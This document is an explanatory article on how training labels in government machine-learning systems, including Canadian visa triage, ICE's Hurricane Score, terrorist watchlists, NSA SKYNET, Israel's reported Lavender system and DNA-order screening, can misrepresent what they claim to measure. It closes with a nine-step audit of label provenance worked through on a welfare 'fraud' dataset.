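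The posts are good evidence that applicants don't understand the decisions, but weak evidence about the sorting system. Only about 5% of the posts fell into topics specific to visitor visas, and their writers rarely mentioned algorithms. People whose visas arrive quickly also have less reason to post. The delays and refusals described in the posts could have happened without any machine learning.

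Lawyers who spoke to New Canadian Media made more specific complaints. Yameena Ansari said that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system sorted them, and that the records they can obtain don't simply state whether the system played a role. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cited internal figures suggesting officers spend less than two minutes on each application. She argued that officers who know a file has been flagged as high-risk tend to look for reasons to refuse it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. However, she had seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. This fits Ansari's complaint about poor records but gives little direct support to the claim that flags cause refusals.

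IRCC replied that its tools are "primarily rules-based", that people oversee them, and that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. "Rules-based" fairly describes how the visitor visa system runs, although some of its rules came from officers' past decisions. New Canadian Media found no independent review of whether the system produces uneven outcomes. IRCC could test for automation bias by giving some officers a random mix of files from every tier and others the usual sorted files, then comparing refusal rates for similar applicants.

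### Decisions that could have gone the other way

A refused applicant can ask the Federal Court to review the decision, but this is expensive, so many refusals stand only because nobody challenged them. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a study of patients after cardiac arrest, defines a related problem, label indeterminacy, in which some correct labels are unknowable and every way of estimating them involves untestable assumptions or arbitrary choices.

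*Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) applied the idea to the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges hears most of the Court's cases. A few go on to the Grand Chamber, whose 17 judges can reach a different conclusion. The paper treated the Grand Chamber's decisions as ground truth, so the correct label for a case that only a Chamber had decided was unknown, because nobody can say what the Grand Chamber would have done.

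They compared nine ways of handling such cases. The table applies each to a Chamber case in which five judges found a violation of the right to a fair trial and two did not.

| Method | Label in the training data |
| --- | --- |
| Keep the Chamber's decision | Violation |
| Train only on Grand Chamber cases | Case left out |
| Do the same, but give more weight to Grand Chamber cases that resemble Chamber cases | Case left out |
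| Copy the label of the most similar Grand Chamber case | Depends on that case |
| Treat each judge's vote as a label | Five copies marked violation and two marked no violation, each with a weight of 1/7 |
| Average the votes | 0.71 |
| Count a violation if any judge found one | Violation |
| Count no violation if any judge voted against one | No violation |
| Keep only unanimous cases | Case left out |

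They used each method on seven versions of the training data and trained one language model for each combination, 63 in total. The models' input was the facts of each case as the Court wrote them up after its ruling. Training cases dated from before 2015 and test cases from 2015 onwards.

The choice of method greatly changed some predictions. For one ordinary Chamber case, the average score for a violation was 0.93 when one judge's vote was enough to label a case a violation, and 0.02 when the researchers kept only unanimous cases. The spread was equally wide for a second case. Steging and Zbiegień read both cases and found no clear reason for the disagreement.

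The test set had only 34 Grand Chamber cases, so it is harder to tell which method works best. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect, the usual method of keeping the Chamber's decisions scored −5, and training only on Grand Chamber cases scored 19, or 23 with the extra weighting. But results for most methods varied widely between versions of the training data. Treating votes as separate labels should lead to the same predictions as averaging them if the model minimises log loss, yet the two methods scored −6 and 2, so differences of that size may be noise.

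Some of the spread in individual predictions may also come from a change in the share of violations in the training data. The researchers balanced violations and non-violations before they changed the labels. Counting every case with at least one vote for a violation as a violation then raises that share, which pushes all the scores up. The problem is just as serious for the person whose case it is, since a developer could defend any of several methods and get a different answer from each.

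Leaving out the uncertain cases brings back the problem of selective labels. For example, parties don't settle lawsuits at random, so the cases that reach a judgment are unrepresentative. But a developer who includes the settled cases has to invent their labels. The same applies to visa refusals that nobody appealed. A developer could at least train models on several defensible sets of labels and send an application to an officer whenever the models disagree.

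### The Hurricane Score

Since February 2019, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has used a model that predicts what immigrants will do rather than what officers will decide. ICE runs a programme that lets some people live in the community under supervision while their immigration cases are pending. According to *Hurricane Score*, an entry in DHS's 2025 inventory of AI systems, the model scores each person in the programme from 1 to 5, with a higher score meaning a higher estimated risk that the person will "abscond". Officers consider the score when they decide whether to tighten or relax someone's supervision. People can't appeal their scores.

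ICE trained the model on inactive cases from the same programme. The inventory entry refers to "prior absconding behavior" in those cases but does not define absconding. *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants* (Parvini, Burke and Bedayn, 2024) is more specific. Drawing on a letter from the department's chief AI officer, Eric Hysen, it reports that the score estimates the risk that someone will fail to check in with ICE officers. The inputs include the person's number of violations, their time in the programme and whether they have a travel document. The inventory also lists sex and age as demographic variables.

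People can miss a check-in without going into hiding. One person may move to another state and cut off all contact, while another misses an appointment because her phone broke or she was in hospital. If ICE labels a case "absconded" only after losing track of the person, the label excludes the second case. If a missed check-in is enough, the model learns to predict check-ins missed for reasons like a broken phone as well as flight. The public description is consistent with either rule.

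The level of supervision can affect the label too. Suppose everyone has a 1% chance of missing any given check-in for an innocent reason. Over a year, the chance of missing at least one is 11% with monthly check-ins and 41% with weekly ones. If a high score leads an officer to require weekly check-ins, the person is more likely to get a violation, which is one of the model's inputs.

Training on inactive cases may also exaggerate the risk of absconding. Suppose 1,000 people join the programme and 100 abscond within two years, after which ICE closes their cases. The other 900 comply, but only 300 of them have their cases closed in that time because immigration courts are slow. Absconders would then make up 25% of the closed cases, although only 10% of participants absconded. A developer can reduce this error by following everyone who joined in a given month for the same length of time.

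Hysen wrote that the score informs human decisions and does not by itself determine detention, deportation or surveillance. Paromita Shah, who directs the immigrant rights group Just Futures Law, objected that people scored as flight risks are more likely to remain in detention, where preparing a legal defence is harder. DHS acknowledges that a wrong score could make supervision too strict or too lenient if officers relied on it heavily.

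The Hurricane Score's problems come from labels, but officials can also change a tool's results directly. Bellissimo describes an older ICE tool, launched in 2013, that helped officers decide whether to detain or release people. In 2017 ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release. The tool's recommendations changed because of this new rule, not because of any training data.

### A plan to predict who would "contribute"

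Also in 2017, ICE proposed a model for which no suitable label existed. Executive Order 13769, which President Trump signed that January, called for a way to evaluate an applicant's likelihood of becoming "a positively contributing member of society". That summer ICE told potential contractors it wanted software to make this assessment automatically, partly from people's online posts.

A model can learn to predict an officer's refusal because the refusal is a real decision. But no agency recorded which immigrants had contributed to society, and the order did not define the phrase. A contractor would have had to choose a proxy label such as income or taxes paid. A grandmother who looks after three children so their parents can work would then count as contributing nothing.

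In November 2017, 54 computer scientists and other experts wrote to DHS that no computational method could reliably measure the traits ICE was looking for. The Washington Post reported in May 2018 that ICE had dropped the machine-learning requirement, saying it had found no ready-made software that could do the job, and planned to pay people to monitor visa holders instead. Even with better software, ICE would have lacked a definition of the traits it wanted to measure.

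### How refusals can produce more refusals

Models that affect which applications officers examine closely can affect the labels they are later trained on. Suppose groups A and B each submit 1,000 visa applications a year, and the department can verify the documents in 400 of the 2,000. Verification always detects false documents, and officers refuse only applicants whose documents it shows to be false. Each year the department trains a model on the previous year's decisions and divides the checks between the groups in proportion to their predicted refusal rates.

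If 10% of the applications in each group contain false documents, but officers happened to refuse 60 people from A and 40 from B last year, A gets 240 checks and B gets 160. The checks find 24 false applications in A and 16 in B. A's refusal rate in the new data is again 1.5 times B's, and it will be in every later year, although the groups behave identically.

A small real difference can grow much larger. Suppose the checks are initially split evenly between A and B, and 10% of A's applications and 11% of B's contain false documents.

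| Year | Checks on A | Checks on B | Refusals in A | Refusals in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 20 | 22 |
| 2 | 190 | 210 | 19 | 23 |
| 11 | 111 | 289 | 11 | 32 |
| 26 | 34 | 366 | 3 | 40 |

By year 26, B's recorded refusal rate is about 12 times A's. Every refusal was correct, so training officers to be fairer would not have helped.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a similar result for police patrols. Their model is an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day someone draws a ball at random, sends an officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. When the crime rates are equal, the long-run share of red balls is random, and its distribution depends only on the starting number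 of each colour. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the neighbourhood with the 11% rate eventually gets all the patrols.

They also simulated the process with data from Oakland, California. Based on estimated drug use, one area should have received 56.7% of the patrols and another the rest, but the simulation ended up sending every patrol to the first. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

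Their correction is to discard a larger share of the records from places that police visit more often. If police go to one neighbourhood 90% of the time, the developer drops 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. Giving records from frequently visited places less weight has the same effect. In the visa example, the department could divide refusals by checks. In year 26 this gives the true rates, 11% for B and about 10% for A, but it requires the department to have recorded which applications it checked.

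Ensign and colleagues assume that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and warn that their solution might fail otherwise. If officers become suspicious of group B and start refusing 5% of its honest applicants, dividing refusals by the number of checks gives a rate of about 15%. The loop also breaks if the department chooses its checks at random, takes its labels from a source the model does not influence, or stops retraining on its own results.

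IRCC's Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, launched in 2023, has some of the features of such a loop. It looks for patterns in cases where officers have confirmed an attempt to misuse the system, for example with fraudulent documents, and the department uses those patterns to choose applications for further verification. IRCC does not share the tool's outputs directly with the officers who decide individual cases, which reduces the risk that they will refuse someone because of a flag. But the loop in the table doesn't depend on officers knowing about flags, so IRCC would also need to verify some applications that the tool had not selected.

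The visitor visa system could create a loop of approvals instead. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives certain applicants approved by Canada in the past 10 years as an example of simple cases. Suppose two sisters in the same circumstances apply, and a lenient officer approves one while a strict officer refuses the other. The next time they apply, the first sister may have her eligibility approved automatically, while the second has to persuade another officer. If IRCC then trains on both results, the training data will contain more evidence that people with earlier approvals are safe. The blind check is a partial remedy, because officers decide those cases without knowing the system's answer. IRCC could train on these decisions and leave out the unchecked automatic approvals, giving each checked tier 1 case ten times the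 usual weight because the check covers one in ten.

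## Security: suspicion, membership and control lists

Refused visa applicants receive a letter, but the US government generally neither confirms nor denies that a person is on its terrorist watchlist, so most people on it never get a chance to point out a mistake.

The watchlist holds names, dates of birth, photographs and fingerprints. The FBI-run Threat Screening Center decides who goes on it. Border officers, consulates, airport security staff and local police check people against it. For most entries, according to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), the nominating agency must have information it can articulate that, taken as a whole, creates a reasonable suspicion that the person is, has been or intends to be involved in terrorism.

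A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, after a hearing at which the defendant can answer the evidence. Reasonable suspicion is a far lower standard, and is also lower than the one Irena's caseworker applied. Fox News' *FBI terror watch list can include those cleared of charges, report says* quotes a 2010 FBI memo under which an acquitted person can stay on the list if the reasonable suspicion remains. An acquittal is consistent with reasonable suspicion, since jurors who are unsure of someone's guilt may still think it quite possible. A developer labeling "terrorists" would mark an acquitted person who is still on the list 1 if the label came from the watchlist and 0 if it came from convictions.

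Some watchlist entries do not meet the standard of reasonable suspicion. The leaked *Watchlisting Guidance* (2014) explains that the list includes certain foreign relatives and associates of suspected terrorists, although officials have too little information to list them in their own right. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) shows that these "exceptions" can include Americans. These entries may help a consulate decide which visa applications to read closely, but a model trained on them learns to treat sharing a home with a suspect as a sign of terrorism, because officials listed people for that reason.

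### Who attracts suspicion

Nominations draw on information from police, intelligence agencies, embassies and foreign governments, and these sources don't watch everyone equally. Suppose countries A and B each have a million adults, 100 of whom are planning attacks. Country A's police send the United States 600 names, 60 of which belong to plotters. Country B sends none, and US agencies find 10 of its plotters themselves. A model trained on the resulting list would rate people from A as 60 times as risky as people from B, although both countries have the same number of plotters.

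People can also come to officials' attention for reasons unrelated to danger. The civil liberties group Statewatch describes the case of Aswad Khan, who believes he was put on the list for refusing to become an FBI informant. US border officers then questioned some of his friends and acquaintances, including people he barely knew. Outsiders can't check his explanation, because the government doesn't disclose its reasons.

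The few corrections on record are hard to interpret. Between December 2021 and September 2023, Americans and permanent residents sent the government 289 complaints about travel problems that turned out to involve the watchlist. GAO found that 88 of them, about 30%, led to the person's removal from the watchlist. Another 21 came from people whom officials had confused with someone on the list. People with a good case may be more likely to complain, so these figures don't show that 30% of all entries are wrong. A removal also doesn't always mean that the original entry was a mistake, because the person may since have cut ties with a suspect.

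Local police could help keep entries accurate by reporting encounters with people who might be on the list, but officers in 12 of the 26 law enforcement entities that GAO interviewed did not do so consistently.

A change of definition can quickly alter the labels. *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026* (Giaritelli, July 2026) reported that US border officers were on course to encounter 12,292 "known or suspected terrorists" that year, about 16 times as many as before, mainly because the government had designated drug cartels as terrorist organisations. If encounters with everyone else stayed constant, about 94% of the positive labels for 2026 would come from the new definition.

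### Looking for 100 people among 10 million

Most people a security model screens are not terrorists, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose an agency screens 10 million people, of whom 100 are targets. If its model detects half of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag about 10,050 people, of whom 50 are targets.

- Real targets flagged: 100 × 0.5 = 50
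- Other people flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flagged person in 200 is a real target, and the agency misses 50 others. If developers cut the model's false alarm rate to a tenth, it would flag 1,000 innocent people and the 50 targets it already flags, so about 95% of the flags would still be wrong. That error rate may be tolerable if a flag leads an analyst to spend ten minutes reading a file, but not if it leads to an arrest.

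### SKYNET and the seven couriers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced this problem when it searched Pakistan's mobile phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. Edward Snowden leaked its slides on the project, *SKYNET*. The slides describe a search through about 55 million phones for users who behaved like known couriers, for example in how often they travelled.

The NSA had seven known courier phones. It held out one at a time, trained a model on the other six and a large random set of Pakistani phones, and checked whether the model could find the one held out. It assumed that the random phones did not belong to couriers. When set to catch half of the couriers, a simple method that measured each phone's distance from the average courier phone wrongly flagged 20% of the random phones. A random forest reduced this to 0.18%.

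To find more positive examples, the researchers then searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in the matching reports, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. With these added to the training data, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%. Across 55 million phones, that would still be about 4,400 false alarms, compared with 99,000 at the earlier rate.

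The extra phones are much weaker examples than the original seven because a report about a courier may also contain his cousin's number. The filter also selected phones whose movements already matched the analysts' idea of a courier. Travel was one of the things the model measured, so it could have learned the analysts' idea rather than how couriers behave.

In Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that the test would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records for both. According to the slides, the NSA held out each courier phone before trying to find it, which answers part of his objection. The slides don't make clear whether it used separate random phones for training and testing.

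Ball's point about numbers is harder to answer, because a model that finds four of seven couriers could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 18% to 90%, even if the seven are a fair sample. They may not be, since the couriers the NSA had already identified could be the careless ones, or might all have worked for the same few leaders. The NSA's own results were also mixed. The extra training data reduced false alarms but made the model slightly worse on a measure that rewards ranking the held-out courier near the top.

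The NSA also ran the model on all 55 million phones. Of the 100 highest-scoring phones, six were ones the agency had already chosen to monitor, compared with an expected 0.13 in a random selection of 100. This is good evidence that the model's scores matched the NSA's earlier suspicions better than chance, but the figures don't show how many of the other 94 phones belonged to couriers.

Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* goes further, linking the model to deadly strikes in its title. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* questions that claim and reports that Ball considered random forests a good method. The slides present preliminary research and do not show that a score led to anyone's death.

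### Lavender and the meaning of "Hamas operative"

+972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that an Israeli system called Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Four of them said it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

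One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. According to the source, the training data included data on civil defence workers and other employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Civil defence workers do jobs such as rescuing people from collapsed buildings, so their phone records may show many urgent calls and sudden journeys. The source worried that a model trained on these workers' data would pick out other civilians who communicated in similar ways.

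The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the military could attack. It added that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful.

| Allegation | Evidence for it | The military's position |
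| --- | --- | --- |
| The military used machine learning to look for unknown militants | A military intelligence officer described such a tool in a 2023 lecture | Denied using AI to predict who is a terrorist |
| Civil defence workers were in Lavender's training data | One anonymous source | Denied having such a model; its statement does not discuss training data |
| Lavender was 90% accurate in a check | Anonymous officers | Its statement gives no accuracy figure |
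| Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target | Anonymous officers | Said its rules require an independent examination |

The first allegation has the strongest support. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the lecture by the head of AI at intelligence unit 8200 and reports that the tool used positive-unlabelled learning and was first used in Gaza in 2021. The organisation believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. This account is hard to reconcile with the military's denial, unless the tool was no longer in use by 2024 or the military meant only that software did not make the final identification.

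The claim about civil defence workers is weaker, though the person who made it was in a position to know. Similar stories elsewhere don't necessarily add support. +972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's report is not independent confirmation (Fortune, 2024). *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the military's systems.

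According to +972 Magazine, staff checked several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and confirmed that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. But Hamas also governed Gaza, and affiliation with it is a much broader category than membership of its armed wing. If the staff used the same loose definition as the people who trained the model, a civil defence worker whom Lavender marked would have counted as correct. One officer also said that the army sometimes lowered the score required for an attack, and the 90% figure would not apply to the people this added.

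Even on the reported figures, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. That is roughly 0.16% of Gaza's non-militant residents, close to the 0.18% false alarm rate of SKYNET's first random forest. But if Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, SKYNET would have flagged 500 of them and 99,000 other people, so only 0.5% of its flags would have been right, compared with about 90% in Gaza. The percentages differ because militants made up a far larger share of Gaza's population than couriers did of Pakistan's.

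### Wrong positive labels and the test score

Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10 million people and 100 real targets, officials have also labelled 900 civil defence workers as targets. The model learns to detect half of each group and still flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Correct labels | 900 workers also labelled as targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People labelled as targets | 100 | 1,000 |
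| Of these, flagged | 50 | 500 |
| Everyone else flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Detection rate in the test | 50% | 50% |
| False alarm rate in the test | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Flags that the test counts as right | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Flags that are really right | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The wrong labels put another 450 innocent people under suspicion. The test counts each of those flags as a success, so the model looks nearly ten times as precise.

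The model will also flag other people because they resemble the workers. If 5,000 unlabelled ambulance drivers and volunteers have similar phone records, and the model flags half of them, that adds 2,500 false alarms. The overall false alarm rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.125%. A developer could easily overlook that increase, even though each of these drivers and volunteers has a 50% chance of being flagged. To find the problem, someone would have to sample the people labelled as targets and check what each of them does, using evidence the labellers did not use.

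### Lists of dangerous organisms

The same gap between a listed name and a real danger exists where nobody is under suspicion. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders to avoid unknowingly supplying part of a dangerous pathogen. US law regulates certain pathogens and toxins by name, as "select agents", and a developer can use that list to label DNA sequences.

Whether a piece of DNA is hazardous depends on what it does. A dangerous bacterium needs many of the same genes as its harmless relatives to grow and divide, so a sequence can come from a listed organism and contribute nothing to disease. A classifier trained on the label "from a listed organism" would still learn to flag that sequence. The flag would correctly identify it as belonging to a regulated organism, but would be a poor guide to whether it could hurt anyone. Regulators recognise part of this problem and exclude some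 weakened strains, including ones used in vaccines, from the rules.

Labels based on function would be closer to the construct, but they are harder to get. Biologists don't know what every gene does, and a gene's effect can depend on the organism it is in. Experiments to find out may be slow, expensive or dangerous.

Researchers and standards bodies, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, have worked on shared test sets for comparing screening tools. Some sequences are ambiguous, because they are common to listed and unlisted organisms or because experts disagree about the hazard. How the testers label these sequences can decide which tool scores higher. Suppose a test has 900 clear sequences and 100 ambiguous ones, and two tools each get 98% of the clear ones right. The first tool flags every ambiguous sequence and the second flags none. If the testers label the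 ambiguous sequences hazardous, the first tool scores 98.2% and the second 88.2%. If they label them harmless, the scores are reversed, and if they leave them out, both tools score 98%.

Testers can avoid this by reporting the ambiguous group separately. A company can then see how many extra orders each tool would send to its biologists, and decide how much of that work to pay for.

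## How to audit where labels come from

The people who test DNA-screening tools can report ambiguous sequences separately because they know which ones are ambiguous. A developer who inherits a column of ones and zeros from a benefits office doesn't know which labels are doubtful, and to find out, someone has to work out how the labels got into the data.

The nine steps below are one way to audit where a label comes from. They combine existing methods from psychology, statistics, content moderation and data documentation, but they are not an established standard, and an auditor could reasonably merge or reorder some of them. The steps that take less work, which mostly involve reading documents, come first.

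| Step | Evidence needed | What failure looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. State the construct | A written definition, with examples that fit it, don't fit it and are borderline | People who use the model define the word differently |
| 2. Find the rule and its original purpose | The law or policy in force at the time, and the manual for the codes | The construct depends on something the rule ignores, such as intent |
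| 3. Identify who decided, and on what standard of proof | Decision letters, training manuals, interviews with staff | Decisions that needed very different levels of proof have the same label |
| 4. Map which cases could never receive the label | Every route by which a case comes up for review, with counts | A whole type of case has no route to a positive label |
| 5. Record later changes and appeals | Dated tribunal results and rule changes | Overturned decisions are still positive |
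| 6. Check how the developer coded missing labels | The query that built the dataset | "Nobody looked" and "looked and found nothing" are both 0 |
| 7. Re-judge a sample | Random samples of positive and unlabelled cases, and experts who can't see the original label | Experts often reject the label, or can't agree with one another |
| 8. Test the model against another outcome | An outcome closer to the construct that played no part in training | The model predicts the label well and the other outcome badly |
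| 9. Decide on permitted uses | The earlier results, and a named person responsible for the decision | Staff use the score for something the evidence doesn't support |

### An audit of a "fraud" column

Suppose the office that dealt with Irena has been using its model to choose whom to investigate, and now hires auditors. The dataset has 100,000 closed claims. A column headed "fraud" is 1 for 5,000 of them and 0 for the rest.

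The auditors first ask what the office means by fraud. The head of investigations means deliberate lying, but the finance team means any overpayment that was the claimant's fault. Since investigators use the score, the auditors adopt the narrower meaning, in which the claimant knowingly gave false information or hid a change to get money.

Definitions tend to be unclear on hard cases, so the auditors also collect examples. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar step in its protocol for researchers who use software to measure qualities such as novelty or creativity in texts. The researchers gather documents that clearly have the quality, clearly lack it or fall near the boundary, and independent experts check whether the measure ranks them sensibly. Li and colleagues present the protocol as a starting point that others should revise. For the benefits office,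 forged payslips are a clear case of fraud, and a caseworker's typing error clearly isn't fraud. A claimant who suspected that a small weekend job might count but decided not to ask is near the boundary.

Next the auditors read the law and the manual for codes 10 to 19, which, as in Irena's case, apply regardless of intent. The audit could stop here if the office renamed the column "overpayment" and used the score only to predict overpayments. But the office wants to keep using the score to find fraud, so the auditors next measure the mismatch between the codes and fraud.

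The decision letters confirm that the column mixes caseworkers' ordinary findings with a few hundred cases that followed a criminal conviction. Another 900 positives have no letter. For two years, software had entered code 14, without a caseworker looking at the claim, whenever payroll records showed income that the claimant had not reported within 30 days.

Relying on payroll records also makes some claimants unlikely to receive the label. Reviews start with a payroll mismatch, a tip or a caseworker's doubts. A claimant who is paid in cash has no payroll record, so without a tip the claim will probably stay at 0, however much income the claimant hides.

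When the auditors match claim numbers with the tribunal's records, they find 150 successful appeals, including Irena's, that are still marked 1. They list these for correction but don't change the column yet, because they want to measure the labels the model learned from. The developer's query shows that caseworkers had reviewed and cleared 5,000 of the 95,000 claims marked 0 and had never looked at the other 90,000.

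### Re-judging 200 positives

The auditors draw 200 of the 5,000 positive cases at random and give the files to experienced caseworkers from another office. The caseworkers conclude that 120 are intentional fraud, 50 are honest mistakes and 30 are official errors, so 60% of the sampled positives match the construct.

Another random sample of 200 would probably give a slightly different figure. A common approximation for the 95% confidence interval is

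p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.6 and n = 200, the interval is 0.6 ± 0.068, or about 53% to 67%. The number of intentional frauds among all 5,000 positives is likely to be between 2,700 and 3,300. The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the experts are too suspicious or too forgiving, the whole interval will be too high or too low.

The 60% reflects two problems that need different remedies. The first is miscoding. Codes 10 to 19 are for overpayments that the claimant caused, so the 30 official errors should not have these codes. By the office's own rule, 170 of the 200 labels (85%) are correct, and better casework could raise that figure. The second problem is that the rule also covers honest mistakes. Only 120 of the 170 correctly coded cases (71%) are fraud, and even perfect casework would leave the other 50 in the column.

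An average can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 140 of the sampled claimants have irregular wages and 60 have steady wages, and the experts find fraud in 72 of the first group and 48 of the second. A positive label is then correct for 51% of the people with irregular wages and 80% of those with steady wages. Multiplying every score by 0.6 would bring the total number of predicted frauds closer to the truth, but it would not change the ranking, which would still place too many people with irregular wages near the top.

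### Why the audit also needs unlabelled cases

Re-judging the 200 positives measures how often a label of 1 is right, but not how much fraud the office missed. If 1% of the 95,000 unlabelled claimants committed fraud, the office missed 950 cases, and the label covers about 3,000 of 3,950 frauds, or 76%. If 5% did, the office missed 4,750 cases, and the label covers only 39%.

Missed fraud makes up a small percentage of unlabelled claims, so the auditors need a larger sample to measure it. If they check 200 unlabelled claims and find 4 frauds, the estimate is 2%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The label might then cover as little as 39% of all fraud or as much as 86%. If they find 40 frauds in a sample of 2,000, the range narrows to about 1.5% to 2.7%, and the label covers roughly 54% to 68% of all fraud.

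The auditors should sample the 5,000 cleared claims and the 90,000 unreviewed ones separately. A cleared claim has a file of bank statements and notes that an expert can reread. An unreviewed claim may have only the application form, and a form that looks correct is very little evidence about whether the claimant is hiding cash wages. For these claims, the experts would have to collect new evidence, much as the US tax authority does in its random audits.

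Including unlabelled claims also keeps the experts from knowing the original decision before they open a file, as they would if every file were a positive.

### What happens when reviewers can see earlier votes

Some of the best evidence on this comes from the classification of child sexual abuse material. Hotlines and police forces review images and videos and add confirmed items to hash databases like the one for terrorist videos. To keep mistakes out, some organisations accept an item only if three trained reviewers agree. Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026), in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, studied how well this triple verification works.

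In initial interviews, 14 experts from seven organisations described widely varying review practices. One organisation had gone from three reviewers to two after deciding that the third added little. Some organisations hid earlier votes from later reviewers, while others displayed them.

They then ran an experiment with the Dutch National Police on 2,031 images and videos that one police expert had already classified. Two more experts reviewed them as part of their normal work. On roughly half the items, they could not see earlier votes and agreed 89.4% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.670. When they could see earlier votes, agreement rose to 97.1% and kappa to 0.893.

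Rottier and colleagues warn that the higher figure may partly reflect reviewers following the votes they had seen. The two conditions also used different items, so the experiment can't measure exactly how much of the rise came from seeing the votes. An auditor should not take 97% agreement at face value when each reviewer knew the previous reviewer's vote. Even with votes visible, at least one of the three reviewers disagreed on 8.4% of files.

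In a focus group afterwards, the two police reviewers explained why they had disagreed. Sometimes one recognised an image as part of a known illegal series, while the other judged it on its own. In other cases they could not tell how old someone was. When in doubt, one reviewer might choose "other" where a colleague would not.

These causes call for different responses. If one expert knows something that another doesn't, the auditor can give both the same information. If they draw the line in different places, a clearer definition may help. If the evidence can't settle the question, adding reviewers won't settle it. Reviewers who agree may still be wrong, since people with the same training can make the same mistake. The experiment treated the answer all three reviewers agreed on as correct, so it measured consistency rather than accuracy.

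In the benefits audit, someone has to remove the original code, the decision letter and any tribunal result from each file before the experts see it. Two experts then judge every file separately. Suppose they both find fraud in 108 of the 200 positives, both reject it in 68 and disagree on 24. After discussion, they classify 12 of the 24 as fraud, which gives the total of 120, or 60%. The auditors should report the disagreement along with the 60%, because the figure could be anywhere from 54% to 66% depending on how the experts resolve those 24 files. Sampling error widens the range to about 47% to 73%.

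Both experts independently rejected the fraud label in 68 files, or 34% of the sample, and that figure stays the same however the other 24 are resolved. The wide range therefore does not by itself show that the experts are no better than the original caseworkers.

### Testing the score and limiting its use

The auditors can now test the model against better labels than the overpayment code. After checking that none of the 200 re-judged positives were in the model's training data, they measure how well its scores separate the 120 frauds from the 80 other cases. The AUC is 0.48, which in a sample this small is no different from guessing. The model may still be good at separating overpaid claimants from everyone else, but it can't distinguish people who lied from people who made a mistake or were affected by someone else's. The auditors could also run Coston's discriminant validity test, using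 irregular wages as the outcome that the score should not predict.

The last step is for the office to decide, in writing, what the score may be used for. In this case, it might allow staff to use the score to choose who gets a reminder about the reporting deadline, but forbid them to open a fraud investigation based on it. The document should also name events that cancel the permission, such as a change in the 30-day rule or in the meaning of a code. Otherwise staff may still rely on the audit five years later, when the column means something else.

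### Existing tools and what they omit

Several existing tools cover part of this work. *Ground Truth Tracings (GTT)* (Kang, 2023) offers a way to trace how a complicated human quality becomes a number that a machine can learn. Kang began by interviewing people who build software to analyse voices. One product was supposed to predict from a candidate's voice whether the person would fit into a team. Tracing its ground truth means asking what "fit" was meant to be, who turned it into a score, and what was lost at each stage. Kang concludes that predicting fit this way was not a feasible task for machine learning.

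The method is deliberately non-mathematical, so it suits the early steps of an audit but doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong. Kang acknowledges that tracing alone doesn't directly address subjectivity, stakes or power, and adds a table for judging whether something is learnable and how much is at stake if the model fails.

In 2018, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that datasets come with datasheets, in which the people who made a dataset explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and what others should or shouldn't use it for. A good datasheet would answer many of the questions in steps 2 to 6, but the people filling it in can write only what they know. The developer at the benefits office could truthfully enter "labels come from closed claims" without knowing that software had added 900 of them, and the format doesn't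 require anyone to check the files.

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support certain decisions. The assessment is a questionnaire whose answers determine an impact level, and higher levels require stronger safeguards. The questions cover the source of the data and whether the department tests for bias, but they are mainly meant to rate the system's risk. A department can finish the questionnaire without re-judging any past decisions. The visitor visa system received a moderate rating even though its training labels were officers' approvals and refusals.

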